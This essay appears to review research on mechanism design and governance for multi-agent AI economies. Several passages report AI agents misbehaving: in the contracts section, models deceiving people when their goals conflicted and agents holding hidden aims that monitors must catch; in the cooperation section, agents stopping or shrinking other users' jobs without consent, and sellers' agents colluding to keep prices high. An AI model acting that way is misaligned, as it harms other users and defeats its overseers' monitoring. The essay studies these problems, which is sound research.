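Some good mechanisms are impractical because people have to report too much information. Deferred acceptance requires a ranking of all the schools, and VCG may require a value for every package of items. Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents will make such mechanisms practical by making it easier to state preferences, verify identities and enforce commitments. An agent that had handled somebody's travel for years could rank 300 hotels in seconds, which its principal wouldn't take the time to do. The designer could then choose a rule for its properties rather than for how little people have to report.

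This is convincing where the agent has good information. But after the short interviews in Project Swap, agents ordered only 61% of pairs of books correctly, and a complete ranking built on such guesses looks more precise than it is.

Aldridge would ask each agent only how much its user cares about a few features, such as price and battery life, and a program would use those weights to match users to products. In 100 simulated markets, 15.6% of agents received a product worth less to them than the average one, compared with 50.3% under random assignment. But the rule isn't strategy-proof, since a search found a false report that helped the agent making it. Letting agents choose in turn did about equally well on Aldridge's combined measure of efficiency and fairness. That older method is strategy-proof and needs only one choice from each agent, so it seems the better option for a limited stock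 of similar goods.

### Contracts for agents with hidden aims

Rauba and colleagues think developers should stop assuming that agents are faithful. An orchestrator can't see everything its subordinates have read or how they reached their answers, and in experiments models have deceived people when their goals conflicted. Economists have long studied the same situation between employers and employees. They distinguish *adverse selection*, where the agent hides what it knows or what it is like before it gets the job, from *moral hazard*, where it hides what it does afterwards.

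In an example from the paper, a mine earns $2,000 if the miner finds gold and $500 if not. Hard work raises the chance of gold from one third to two thirds, but the owner can't observe effort. Suppose hard work costs the miner the equivalent of $30. A fixed wage gives the miner no reason to work hard. A bonus of b for finding gold makes hard work worthwhile if (2/3 − 1/3)b ≥ 30, so b must be at least $90. With a $90 bonus, the owner's average income after paying the bonus rises from $1,000 to $1,440.

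The argument for this approach is that the owner can check results without knowing what the agent is thinking. The owner can also screen agents before delegating and monitor them afterwards. But the bonus works because the owner knows that miners want money. A designer who doesn't know a model's hidden aims can't tell which reward would outweigh them, or whether rewards would affect its behavior at all. Monitoring and limits on access don't require knowing those aims, so they are probably the more useful of the economists' tools here. Contracts also can't explain the sepsis teams, which failed without any sign of hidden aims.

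### Training agents to cooperate

All these proposals need a designer, which many shared workspaces lack. Paliskara and colleagues note that a team lead or extra guidance may not be available in systems that arise on their own. They suggest studying how to train agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users. An agent would carry a cooperative disposition into any workspace, including those without written rules.

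The results suggest that models' dispositions already differ. When sharing the budget, agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. However, runs with this interference usually scored higher on total value, so training an agent to respect others' jobs may lower the group's total value.

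Considerate agents raise two larger difficulties. First, a principal may prefer an agent that puts its own user first, and a considerate agent is easy to exploit if its counterparts aren't considerate. Second, cooperation can harm outsiders. For example, two sellers' agents that care about each other's profits have a reason to keep prices high.

Some coordination failures can be reduced without relying on agents' goodwill or changing their incentives. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that all saw the same record and had to spread their requests between options. Groups running on a model called Sol completed an average of 6.00 of eight possible jobs. Adding the same number to every agent's prompt lowered this to 5.12, while giving each agent a different number raised it to 7.25. The total number of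 requests for the main option hardly changed, but they were spread more evenly across the groups. Gemini also did best with different numbers, while Haiku always chose the same option and gained nothing. Identical agents with the same information tend to make the same choice, and giving each a different number can be enough to make them choose differently.

### Who sets the rules

Mechanism design takes the designer's goal as given. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) asks who gave the designer that role. It borrows Thomas Hobbes's idea that a representative's agreements bind whoever authorised them. If a user authorises an agent to book a room, the booking binds the user. But thousands of such bookings also produce going prices and standard terms that nobody authorised, and these limit what every later agent can obtain.

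Inspecting the agents one at a time may not reveal the problem. In an earlier experiment by Baronchelli and colleagues, language-model agents earned a reward for choosing the same name as a partner. Whole populations settled on shared names, and could strongly favour one even when no individual agent preferred it.

Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms, rather than the single sovereign Hobbes proposed as a remedy for disorder. This is a serious objection to designed economies, because the platform that hands out equal credits also decides what they can buy and when they expire, and a strategy-proof rule offers no protection if the platform chose the rule's goal to suit itself.

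Users can leave a platform, but leaving helps little if the best shops and employers deal only with that platform's agents. A2A now belongs to a foundation instead of Google, but the foundation governs the format of messages, not the terms that agents agree to in them.

Baronchelli would divide the powers among different institutions, as financial markets do. An exchange might run the auction, for example, while a regulator inspects its records and a court hears complaints. He asks whether somebody harmed by an outcome that many agents produced together can reach a person with the authority to correct it. The protocols don't yet provide for this. Kang and Diponegoro found that none of the five they examined defines when a group decision must go to a human.
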